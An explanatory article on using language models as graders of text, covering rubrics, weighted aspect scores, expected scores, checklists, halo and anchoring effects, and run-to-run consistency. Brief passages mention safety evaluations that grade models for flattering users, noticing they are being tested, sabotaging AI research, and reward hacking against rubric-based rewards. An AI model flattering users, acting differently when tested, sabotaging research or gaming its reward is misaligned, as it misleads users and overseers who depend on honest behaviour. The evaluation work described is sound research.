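# Language models as graders of text: aspect scores, weights and consistency between runs

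## What does it mean for a language model to grade a text?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If the model is given a document and instructions for marking it, the continuation can be a score. A model prompted or trained to do this is a *grader*. Much of the literature calls it an "LLM judge" and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The written instructions are the *rubric*. A rubric names the qualities to score, called *aspects* (readability, for example), and explains what each score level means. A formula can then combine the aspect scores into a single number.

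Researchers rank AI systems by such scores, and developers train new models to raise them. But a score may not measure the quality it is named for, and the same text may get a different score when it is graded again.

### Why people hand grading to a model

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarization, score a text by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference version written by a person. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Rating Roulette* that such metrics work well for translation when several references exist but fail on more open-ended tasks. Shared wording is a poor measure of quality in those tasks because two good reports on the same factory may have hardly a phrase in common, and a poor report can still use all the right vocabulary.

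*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with human ratings of machine-written news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Three versions of ROUGE had average rank correlations with the human ratings of 0.17 to 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A grader built on GPT-4 reached 0.51, which is a large improvement, but it would still put many summaries in a different order than people would.

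People can be paid to grade text instead. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, paid an English teacher $140 to rate 200 stories. Collecting the human ratings took over a week, including recruitment, while a model did the same job in a few hours for under $5. Three teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 on how enjoyable it was, but all three gave the same score to fewer than one in ten of the human-written stories.

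Chiang and Lee were also the first to propose model grading as a substitute for human evaluation. They gave several models the same instructions, stories and questions as the teachers, and asked for scores on grammaticality, cohesiveness, likability and relevance. Half of the 400 stories were written by people and half by GPT-2, an early and weak language model. The teachers and the two strongest models preferred the human stories on all four aspects, while two weaker models showed no clear preference. Agreement on individual stories was weaker. The rank correlation between the teachers' average scores and one strong model's scores ranged from 0.12 for grammaticality to 0.43 for relevance. A model can therefore identify the better of two groups of texts and still judge individual texts poorly.

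*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) popularized the name "LLM-as-a-judge". In the study, GPT-4 and human experts compared chatbot answers to 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The results without ties did much to gain the method acceptance. They show that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but not that its judgments were correct.

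By late 2026, *Judging the Judges* (2026) had called model grading the dominant paradigm for evaluation, and *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) describes its spread into the social sciences. One large use is in benchmarks such as HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Each conversation has its own grading criteria, more than 48,000 in all, according to UK AISI's *HealthBench* page. The grader was GPT-4.1, and The Decoder reported that its judgments matched those of doctors about as often as doctors' judgments matched each other.

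Language models also grade text in safety testing. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one model stages a conversation with the model under test, and a grader then scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation lists 38 built-in aspects, including unprompted flattery of the user and awareness of being in a test. The grader gives each aspect a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it heavily when testing whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

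Developers also use grades to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and the training procedure makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A program can check the answer to a sum but not the quality of medical advice, so developers use a grader to supply the reward for such advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) tests two ways of producing this reward. In the first, the grader answers yes or no to each criterion on a weighted list, and a formula adds up the results. In the second, the grader sees all the criteria and their importance and gives one overall score.

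*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the first kind. The reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns. An answer that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2 gets 4/6, or about 0.67. Criteria for bad properties have negative weights, and an answer that avoids a bad property earns the absolute value of its weight.

Using a language model to grade text for training is cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), grading for 50 training steps cost about $12. A grader's quirks also matter more in training, because they can pass into the model that trains on its scores. *Judging the Judges* found that changing the grader changed the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same.

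### One grading call, step by step

An organization that receives many written reports might want to grade each one from 1 to 5 on three aspects. Descriptiveness is how fully a report describes the situation, actionability is how readily a reader could act on its recommendations, and readability is how easily it reads. The organization might give the first two a weight of 0.4 each and readability a weight of 0.2.

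In *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction* (van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh, 2025), a model scored written explanations of a production process from 1 to 10 on completeness, identification of bottlenecks and suggested improvements. The overall score was the average of the three, which is a weighted total with equal weights. Van Oerle and colleagues treated the results as signals for comparing explanations rather than as ground truth, which seems appropriate because nobody had yet compared the scores with human ratings.

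To have a model grade a text, a program first assembles a prompt. In G-Eval, the prompt contained a description of the task, a definition of the aspect, a list of evaluation steps, the text, and an empty form for the score. Some rubrics also describe the score levels. In van Oerle and colleagues' rubric, a score of 4 to 6 meant that the text mentioned all main elements but lacked detail, and a 10 required an accurate account with no omissions. Without such descriptions, a model grading readability has only that word and the end points of the scale to guide it.

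Next the model writes its answer. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) prints a complete template that requires a whole number from 1 to 5, a justification of at most 30 words, and a supporting excerpt of at most 20 words from the text. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so reasoning can influence the score only if it comes first. In this template the justification comes after the score, so although it may be a sensible account of the text, it is weak evidence of how the model arrived at the score.

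A program then has to extract the scores from the model's answer. Many prompts therefore require JSON, a format of labeled fields that software reads easily. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) does so to allow automated parsing. Chiang and Lee let the models write freely and extracted the numbers with simple rules. Some of ChatGPT's answers gave no rating for likability and stated instead that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, so Chiang and Lee regenerated those answers until a rating appeared. A well-designed program checks that every score is present and within the scale, and records how often it had to request a new answer.

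Finally, the program multiplies each aspect score by its weight and adds the products to get the *weighted total*. In the running example, the weights add up to one, so the total stays on the scale from 1 to 5. This step doesn't require the language model.

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes grading in general as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the text and, optionally, a reference answer, and returns a result, an explanation and feedback for improving the text. Two types of evaluation are *pointwise* grading, which scores one text alone, and *pairwise* grading, which picks the better of two. For 100 reports, pointwise grading takes 100 calls, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Li and colleagues point out that the two can also contradict each other, since a text scored 5 does not always win a direct comparison against a text scored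 4.

A grader can also skip the aspects and give one overall score, called a *holistic score*. When there are several aspects, the designer can ask for all the scores in one call or make a separate call for each. The creativity template covers one aspect per call, while van Oerle and colleagues asked for all three together.

A *run* is one complete grading of a text. Repeated runs use the same text, prompt, model and settings but can still give different scores. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model chooses each next token. At 0 the model takes the most probable token. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used 0 for most of its tests to get "as much repeatability as possible", a phrase that does not guarantee identical answers.

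### Consistency and validity

A grader that gives every text a 3 has perfect *run-to-run consistency*, which is how closely its repeated runs agree with each other. But its scores lack *validity* (how far a score measures what it is meant to measure), because a superb report and a page of nonsense both get a 3. The grader could still look good in a careless check. If human readers give a 3 to 60 reports out of 100, it agrees with them 60% of the time.

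Real graders show milder forms of this. Liu and colleagues found that for some tasks one digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, dominates the scores. A grader can also fail in the opposite way, by varying too much between runs. If the right score for a report is 4 and the grader gives it 3, 4 and 5 equally often, its average is correct but any single score is unreliable.

Making a grader more consistent does not necessarily make it more valid. Zheng and colleagues added sample judgments to the prompt that asked GPT-4 to compare two answers. GPT-4 then gave the same verdict after they swapped the order of the answers in 77.5% of cases, up from 65%, but its agreement with human judges stayed about the same.

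The problem persists in newer models. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared the scores that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three human annotators gave to legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the humans, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the models share a scoring pattern of their own.

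I would read the second half of that result with some caution.

When three people agree so little, their average is noisy, and even an excellent grader could not track it closely. The first half alone shows that graders can agree with one another without agreeing with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, likewise found graders whose scores were consistent but wrong, each erring in its own direction.

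People usually check validity by correlating a grader's scores with human ratings or some other reference. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this tests only one aspect of validity. They adopt a view from measurement theory that a score is valid when people can meaningfully interpret it in terms of a defined concept. A grader for "actionability" could match the ratings of three people who had never agreed on what the word meant, and it would be hard to say what either set of scores measured.

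### Two reports with the same total

The organization now grades two reports, X and Y, once each.

| Report | Descriptiveness (weight 0.4) | Actionability (weight 0.4) | Readability (weight 0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1.6 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 3.8 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 3.8 |

Reports X and Y have equal totals because the formula counts one point of actionability as much as two points of readability. X reads beautifully, but it leaves its reader less sure what to do than Y, which is plainer and more useful.

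That exchange makes sense only if the three scores are separate measurements. Suppose X's descriptiveness deserved a 3, but the grader scored it higher because X's polished style made the whole report seem better. The total should then be 3.4, and the grader has counted X's style twice, under both readability and descriptiveness.

The tie also depends on the weights. Shifting 0.1 from readability to actionability puts Y ahead, 3.9 to 3.6, and shifting 0.1 the other way puts X ahead, 4.0 to 3.7. Someone chose the weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and we can't tell from the scores whether that choice was right.

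The model has also graded each report only once. If a second run changed a single score by one point, that report's total would change by 0.4 for descriptiveness or actionability, or by 0.2 for readability. Any one of these changes alone would put one report ahead of the other.

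## How does a grader arrive at a score for one aspect?

At the point in its answer where the score belongs, a grader assigns a probability to every possible next token. When it grades the actionability of a report, for example, it might give "3" a probability of 0.2, "4" a probability of 0.5 and "5" a probability of 0.3. The wording of the rubric and any reasoning the grader writes before the score change these probabilities. The designer has to choose how to turn them into a score, and taking the most probable number is only one option.

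### Definitions, score levels and reference answers

G-Eval's prompt describes a coherent summary as well organized, with each sentence adding to the ones before it. When Liu and colleagues removed the description from the prompt, the average rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.51 to 0.48.

Human raters do not always follow the definition. The summaries in that test came from SummEval, a collection that defines fluency as the absence of formatting, capitalization and grammar errors. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that SummEval's raters often went by overall readability instead. If a grader follows the written definition closely, its scores would then correlate less well with the raters' scores.

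A rubric can also describe the score levels. For actionability, a 1 could mean that the report recommends nothing, a 3 that it recommends actions without saying who should take them or when, and a 5 that it gives an owner and a date for every action. A prompt can include a reference answer, which is an example of a text that deserves the top score.

Two studies seem to disagree about how much this detail helps. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) used BiGGen Bench, a set of varied chatbot tasks, each with specific criteria written by people. They removed the criteria, the reference answer or both from the prompt, and measured how well the average of five scores correlated with human scores. Removing either lowered the correlation, and removing both lowered it a lot.

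Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested language models as graders on 34 aspects from eight datasets, without reference answers. In one prompt they asked only for a judgment of quality, in another they added the name of the aspect, and in a third they added a definition and a description of every score level. They also scored each text without a prompt, using its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Text that resembles what the model would write has a low perplexity.

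| Study | Information about quality in the prompt | GPT grader | Llama 70B grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | Definition and all score levels | 0.469 | 0.367 |
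| Murugadoss and colleagues | Name of the aspect | 0.468 | 0.349 |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | None | 0.414 | 0.299 |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | No prompt, perplexity only | not tested | 0.295 |

The numbers are correlations with human scores. They can be compared only within a study, because the studies used different texts. The GPT grader was GPT-4o in the first study and GPT-4 Turbo in the second.

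The results conflict less than they first appear to, because Yamauchi and colleagues' criteria include the aspect itself as well as the score levels. The comparable change in the other study is therefore from the prompt with no information to the one with the full rubric. That change added 0.055 for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 0.075 for GPT-4o when Yamauchi and colleagues added criteria to a prompt that already had a reference answer. Nearly all of the 0.055 came from naming the aspect. Consistent with this, Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five levels.

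The remaining difference probably comes from what the rubrics contained. A model's training data includes many uses of the word "coherence", but the model can't infer from them what a particular task requires. In the running example, the rubric for "readability" may need little more than the aspect's name. If the organization expects every recommendation to name a department, the rubric has to include that requirement.

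For Mistral, a small open model, perplexity correlated better with human scores than grading with the full rubric did (0.324 against 0.311). On aspects of presentation such as fluency, Murugadoss and colleagues report a correlation of 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting. Some graders may therefore mostly reward familiar-looking text, regardless of the rubric. That can't fully explain their scores, because on a set of rated conversations the correlation was only 0.19 for perplexity but about 0.43 for prompting.

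In the BiGGen Bench test, repeated runs would not have revealed a poor rubric. When GPT-4o graded without criteria or a reference, the correlation between its scores and human scores dropped by more than a quarter, but the agreement between its own runs only fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

Reference answers also help with some open-ended writing. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of grading short stories for creativity. Graders that scored the stories directly had an average agreement with human scores of 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A method that used human-written stories as references reached 0.58. A single reference could still mislead a grader if an excellent report takes a different approach.

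### The expected score

G-Eval also introduced a widely used way of turning the model's probabilities into a score. The method has two parts beyond the ordinary prompt.

In G-Eval, the model writes its own evaluation steps from the task description and the definition of the aspect. For coherence, GPT-4's steps were roughly to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The same steps go into the prompt for every summary. Liu and colleagues call them a chain of thought. That term usually means reasoning about the case at hand, but the grader writes no reasoning about the individual summary because G-Eval's form asks only for scores. Leaving out the steps lowered the average correlation from 0.514 to 0.500.

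The second part replaces the single chosen number with an average over all possible scores. Liu and colleagues had noticed that models usually give whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, which produces many ties. The *expected score* is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_i s_i \times p(s_i)$$

With probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for scores 3, 4 and 5, this gives

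$$3 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.3 = 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1$$

The first report's most probable score is 4. A second report with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 has the same most probable score, but its expected score is 3.7. If actionability has a weight of 0.4, the first report is 0.16 ahead in the weighted total when expected scores are used, and the two reports tie when the most probable scores are used.

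A model may give some probability to tokens that are not scores, such as the first word of a sentence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore divides the probability-weighted sum of the scores by the total probability of the allowed scores. Suppose that scores 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27, and the remaining 0.10 goes to other tokens. The weighted sum is 3.69, which is too low. Dividing it by 0.9 gives 4.1.

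For GPT-3.5, expected scores raised the average rank correlation from 0.35 to 0.40. For GPT-4 the gain was only about 0.01.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested the idea much more widely. It compared the mean of the grader's score distribution (the expected score) with its mode (the most probable score) on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A method earned one point for picking the same answer as the people and half a point for a tie. The mean did better in 92 of 120 cases across four models, two benchmarks and several forms of grading.

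On one benchmark, models scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning. Using the mean of the score distribution instead of the mode raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

Almost all of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and the expected score picked the better answer in 72% of those. A tie already counts as half correct, so breaking the ties adds 17% × 22%, or about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points. The same calculation accounts for nearly all of Llama's gain. Expected scores are therefore most useful for ranking texts of similar quality, and matter less if the organization only wants to know whether a report is roughly a 4.

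The expected score treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the rubric's levels may not be evenly spaced. It can also hide how spread out the distribution is, since an expected score of 3 could come from near-certainty about 3 or from an even split between 1 and 5. If the model puts too much probability on high scores, the expected score will also be too high.

Many interfaces do not provide token probabilities. GPT-4's did not when Liu and colleagues ran their tests, so they had it grade each summary 20 times at temperature 1, where the samples follow the model's own probabilities. If 4 of the 20 runs give a 3, 10 give a 4 and 6 give a 5, the average is 4.1. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also averages 20 runs this way. Fewer runs may be enough. Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five and found that the mean correlated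 better with human scores than the median, the most common score or a single run at temperature 0. Lee and colleagues averaged three on a set of conversations and saw no improvement over a single score.

### Longer scales

A designer who wants finer distinctions could use a scale from 1 to 100, but this works well only if the method uses the whole probability distribution over scores, not just the most probable one. When Wang, Zhang and Choi lengthened their scale from 9 points to 99, ties between GPT-4o's most probable scores rose from 17% to 20%. Llama's fell from 35% to 24%, still high for a 99-point scale. Both models evidently use a few numbers much more often than the rest. When the score was the mean of the distribution, rounded to the nearest whole number, the longer scale cut GPT-4o's ties from 16% to 3%.

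Safety researchers use expected values to score text on long scales. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o grades answers from 0 to 100 on alignment and coherence. Each score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigns to each. For example, if it assigns a 60% probability to 30 and a 40% probability to 40, the score is 34.

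Evidence from newer graders is harder to interpret. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 responses to a six-step creative problem-solving exercise. With direct scoring, agreement with human scores was only 0.04 for one aspect scored from 1 to 10 and 0.03 for another. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to the wide scales, but the aspect seems to matter more than the number of levels. In the same study, agreement was between 0.07 and 0.15 for five aspects scored from 1 to 5, while originality, scored from 0 to 16, reached 0.36 in one step and 0.32 in another.

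Graders look more accurate on very short scales partly because, with only two options, they will often match the reference label by luck. In *Autorubric*'s test of chatbot answers, the grader matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion for factual accuracy. On four criteria with ordered levels, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, though it came within one level in 85% to 93% of cases. On a measure that corrects for chance and gives credit for near misses, one of the four ordered criteria, naturalness, scores 0.72, compared with 0.64 for factual accuracy.

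### Reasoning before the score

A grader that reasons before scoring can write that a report sets no deadlines, which makes a low actionability score more probable. The drawback is that once the model has written that the recommendations are clear and specific, it may assign nearly all the probability to one score, even if a different line of reasoning would have led to another.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing. On a 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, which leaves little spread for the expected score to average over. When they used the mean, scoring without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning lowered accuracy slightly for GPT-4o, from 88.0% to 87.4%, and more for Llama 3.1 8B, from 79.3% to 72.7%. A designer who wants both reasoning and an average can run the grader several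 times and average the scores, so that the result covers different lines of reasoning.

The rubric also affects whether reasoning helps. With full criteria and a reference answer, Yamauchi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's correlation was nearly the same with reasoning (0.666) as without it (0.664). When they removed the criteria and the reference answer, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.49. Reasoning seems able to partly make up for a thin rubric but seems to add little to a good one. *Autorubric* also calls the evidence mixed and makes reasoning an optional setting.

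In the creative problem-solving test, more reasoning did not help the 2026 models either. Their average agreement with human scores was 0.24 when they scored directly and 0.22 when they worked through the exercise step by step. The two human raters had a reliability of 0.84, so the models' agreement could have been much higher.

Splitting the job between two models improved agreement in CreaEval, a system by Wang, Wu and colleagues. One model reads the response and writes down evidence for each aspect. A second model gives the scores using this evidence and the rubric, without seeing the response. Agreement reached 0.64, compared with 0.21 when a single call did both the analysis and the scoring. The first model still does some of the judging, because its evidence includes phrases such as "low importance". The second model also cannot recover anything the first one missed. When the first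 model had to extract evidence for all six steps at once, agreement fell to 0.01.

### Checklists

A grader can score actionability by answering several yes-or-no questions about it instead of judging it on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

CheckEval, the method of Lee and colleagues, builds such checklists in stages. People first divide an aspect into narrower parts, because models that did this alone tended to mix up aspects such as coherence and fluency. People then write a few questions, for example whether all words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o adds variations and more detailed versions, such as whether names are spelled correctly. Finally, GPT-4o removes duplicates, questions that belong to another aspect, and questions where "yes" would not mean better quality. For the news summaries, three to five starting questions per aspect grew into 23 to 35.

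Other methods have a model write the whole checklist. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prints a prompt that asks for two to eight precise questions, with "yes" always meaning success. Four questions for actionability could be applied to this short report:

> Line 3 stopped four times last week because its feed belt slipped. The belt should be replaced by Friday, and the line should then be checked to confirm that it runs for a full week without stopping. Staff should also load the line more carefully.

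| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report recommend at least one specific action? | Yes | Replace the belt |
| Does it name a person or team responsible for each action? | No | Nobody is responsible for the belt |
| Does it give a deadline for each action? | No | Careful loading has no date |
| Does it explain how to check whether an action worked? | Yes | A full week without stopping |

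Two of the four answers are "yes", so the score is 0.5. The program can convert this to the scale from 1 to 5 by multiplying it by 4 and adding 1, which gives 3. The organization can see from the other two answers why the report did not score higher.

The score in this example also depends heavily on wording. If the third question asked for a deadline for *at least one* action, the answer would be "yes" and the score would be 4. In a checklist of 25 questions, one changed answer would move the aspect score by only 0.16, but the grader would also be more likely to count the same fault twice.

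Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval using 12 graders. On the news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for CheckEval and 0.40 for G-Eval. The gain was large for GPT-4o, from 0.32 to 0.50, and negligible for GPT-4 Turbo, from 0.51 to 0.52. Lee and colleagues ran G-Eval with a single score at temperature 0, instead of the expected score used in Liu and colleagues' original design.

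Checklists made a bigger difference to agreement between graders, which was 0.48 with checklists and 0.09 with scores from 1 to 5. Having only two possible answers does not explain the gap by itself, because agreement only rose to 0.11 when Lee and colleagues converted the 1 to 5 scores into high and low. However, the checklist figure appears to measure agreement on individual questions, and graders should find it easier to agree about spelling than about fluency as a whole.

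Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found weaker benefits. They tried six ways of writing checklists with eight graders. In pairwise grading, six of the eight did worst with no checklist. In scoring from 1 to 5, four of the eight did worst with a basic checklist, and no way of writing checklists was best throughout.

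The two studies used checklists differently, though. In CheckEval, a formula computes the score from the answers. In Furuhashi and colleagues' study, the graders answered the questions and then chose an overall score themselves, so the checklist worked more like reasoning before a score. Furuhashi and colleagues' results do not rule out a benefit from computing the score from the answers.

Yes-or-no answers work poorly when quality varies within a text. If the first half of a long report is well organized and the second half is disorganized, neither answer is right. Lee and colleagues also found that very poor texts could fail almost every question on some aspects, so the scores barely distinguished bad texts from terrible ones. Partial credit is one remedy. In GIM, a reasoning benchmark from Meta (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a grader can give each criterion any value from 0 to 1.

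GIM's rules for writing criteria are useful for any checklist. Each criterion should cover one thing, and a grader should be able to judge it without the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" meets the second requirement, but "Calculates the length of side AB" doesn't, because the grader has to work out the correct length. Even with criteria written this way, five graders differed in average leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points.

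Checklists remain popular in 2026. *AutoChecklist* (2026) is a software package with ten ready-made configurations based on published methods, some of which give the questions different weights. Lee and colleagues tried learning such weights from human ratings and found no reliable improvement.

### Graders trained for the job

All of these methods can use a general-purpose model, but developers can also train a model specifically to grade. The best-known examples are the open Prometheus models, which learned to score texts against a rubric in the prompt. According to Furuhashi and colleagues, Prometheus's developers wrote 50 rubrics by hand and used GPT-4 to produce more.

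This training does not guarantee that the model will use a new rubric well. In Murugadoss and colleagues' tests, Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with human scores when it received the full rubric, while its perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.33. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, the 7-billion-parameter version, using expected scores without reasoning, picked the better answer 75.2% of the time on one benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, did so 79.3% of the time.

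Training on human grades for the same task looks more promising. On a set of chemistry answers with 27 yes-or-no criteria, *Autorubric* reports 80.7% accuracy for Gemini 3 Flash with five graded examples in the prompt. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, had reached 86.8% in earlier work after training on graded answers. In the creative problem-solving test, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 70% of the human-scored responses had an agreement of 0.47 with human scores on the rest, about twice the figure for direct scoring by the much larger models. This was still well below the 0.64 for CreaEval, which required no training.

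## Do separate aspect scores measure separate things?

A grader that gives a report 4 for descriptiveness, 3 for actionability and 5 for readability may have measured three qualities, or it may have made one general judgment and repeated it with small variations. An aspect score should therefore agree with human scores for the same aspect, and it should not merely repeat the scores for other aspects. Psychologists call the first property *convergent validity* and the second *discriminant validity*.

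Studies of graders usually run only the first test, and a grader can pass it without assessing the aspect. Suppose people's scores for descriptiveness and actionability have a correlation of 0.6. A grader that matched the human descriptiveness scores exactly and gave the same scores for actionability would have a correlation of 0.6 with the human actionability scores. That would look respectable next to published results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared graders with medical experts and found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found a similar problem with labels in five public datasets, where methods that were blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels.

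The second test compares scores across aspects. A grader's actionability scores should correlate better with people's actionability scores than with people's descriptiveness scores. The grader's scores for two aspects should also be about as similar to each other as people's scores for those aspects are.

### Why correlated scores do not prove halo

*Halo* is the influence of a general impression on scores for separate aspects. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since 1920. Halo raises the correlation between aspect scores, but a high correlation is not reliable evidence of halo because good texts are often good in several ways. For example, someone who describes a problem fully will often also explain what to do about it, so accurate scores for those two aspects would correlate.

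In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had LLM graders score student essays on five aspects. The average correlation between aspects ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the grader. It was 0.64 in the human scores for the same essays, so the raw correlations alone don't show a fault in the LLM graders.

To isolate halo, Sunkavalli first used a statistical model to remove the similarity that comes from the essays themselves. The model predicts how likely an essay is to get score $k$ instead of the next score down:

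$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall quality of the essay, $\alpha$ is the severity of the grader, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the aspect, $\rho$ is the effect of the run, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$. The model uses these values to compute an expected score for every combination of essay, grader and aspect. The *residual* is the difference between the actual score and the expected one.

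In the running example, the model might predict that a grader will give a report 3.4 for descriptiveness and 3.1 for actionability. If the grader gives it 4 and 4, the residuals are +0.6 and +0.9. Sunkavalli's measure of halo is the average correlation between one grader's residuals on different aspects. It is high if a report that scores higher than predicted on one aspect usually scores higher than predicted on the others too.

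A weakness of this measure is that the model gives each essay only one quality number, so two aspects that are truly related, such as grammar and vocabulary, can have correlated residuals even without a halo effect.

### Early evidence of confusion

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 analyze each SummEval news summary and then score it on fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency (whether the summary is faithful to the article). Its scores correlated moderately with human scores for the same aspect, from 0.41 for fluency to 0.58 for coherence. But its scores for one aspect sometimes correlated better with human scores for a clearly different aspect, and most pairs of its aspect scores correlated more strongly with each other than the same pairs of human scores did. In its written analyses, GPT-3.5 also brought other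 aspects into its assessment of fluency.

Hu and colleagues then designed a better test, which edits a text in one way and checks which scores change. They had GPT-4 make 18 kinds of edits to 1,000 texts. One kind adds spelling mistakes, and another turns a statement into its opposite. They define fluency to include grammar, so spelling mistakes should lower the scores for both, but not the score for informativeness. Human annotators checked which aspects each edit ought to affect.

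This design avoids the problem with correlations because the two versions of the text are otherwise identical. It also tests both whether scores change when they should and whether they stay the same when they should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out that some research on grader bias looks only at edits that should *not* change a verdict, and a grader that ignored every edit would pass such a test.

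The same method would work on the short factory report about Line 3 and its slipping feed belt:

| Edit to the report | Descriptiveness | Actionability | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "because its feed belt slipped" | Lower | Same | Same |
| Delete "by Friday" | Same | Lower | Same |
| Change "stopped" to "underwent a cessation of operation" | Same | Same | Lower |

Hu and colleagues found confusion between aspects even in GPT-4, the strongest model they tested. Models have improved a great deal since, so the method will probably be useful for longer than the result.

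When a grader scores several aspects in one answer, its earlier scores can also influence later ones. An 8 for the first aspect can make an 8 for the second more likely. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) call this *anchoring* in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 score the SummEval summaries from 1 to 10 on four aspects in a single answer, with coherence first and consistency second. The correlation between these two scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 in the human scores.

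A correlation of 0.979 means the second score adds almost no information to the first. The gap between this correlation and the human one somewhat exaggerates the problem, because people gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little rarely correlate strongly with anything.

The figure also doesn't show that anchoring was the cause, because a general impression could have shaped both scores independently. In a second experiment that bears more directly on the cause, Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to different positions in the answer and measured how well GPT-3.5's scores for it agreed with expert scores. The rank correlation was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. Earlier scores therefore seem to interfere with later ones, but the loss of agreement is small, so most of the resemblance between aspects probably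 has another source.

### Aspects that collapse together

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how a grader judges their answers. Correlations between scores for most of the aspects were above 0.93. A chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, as shown by such scores, would mostly be small deviations from a single number.

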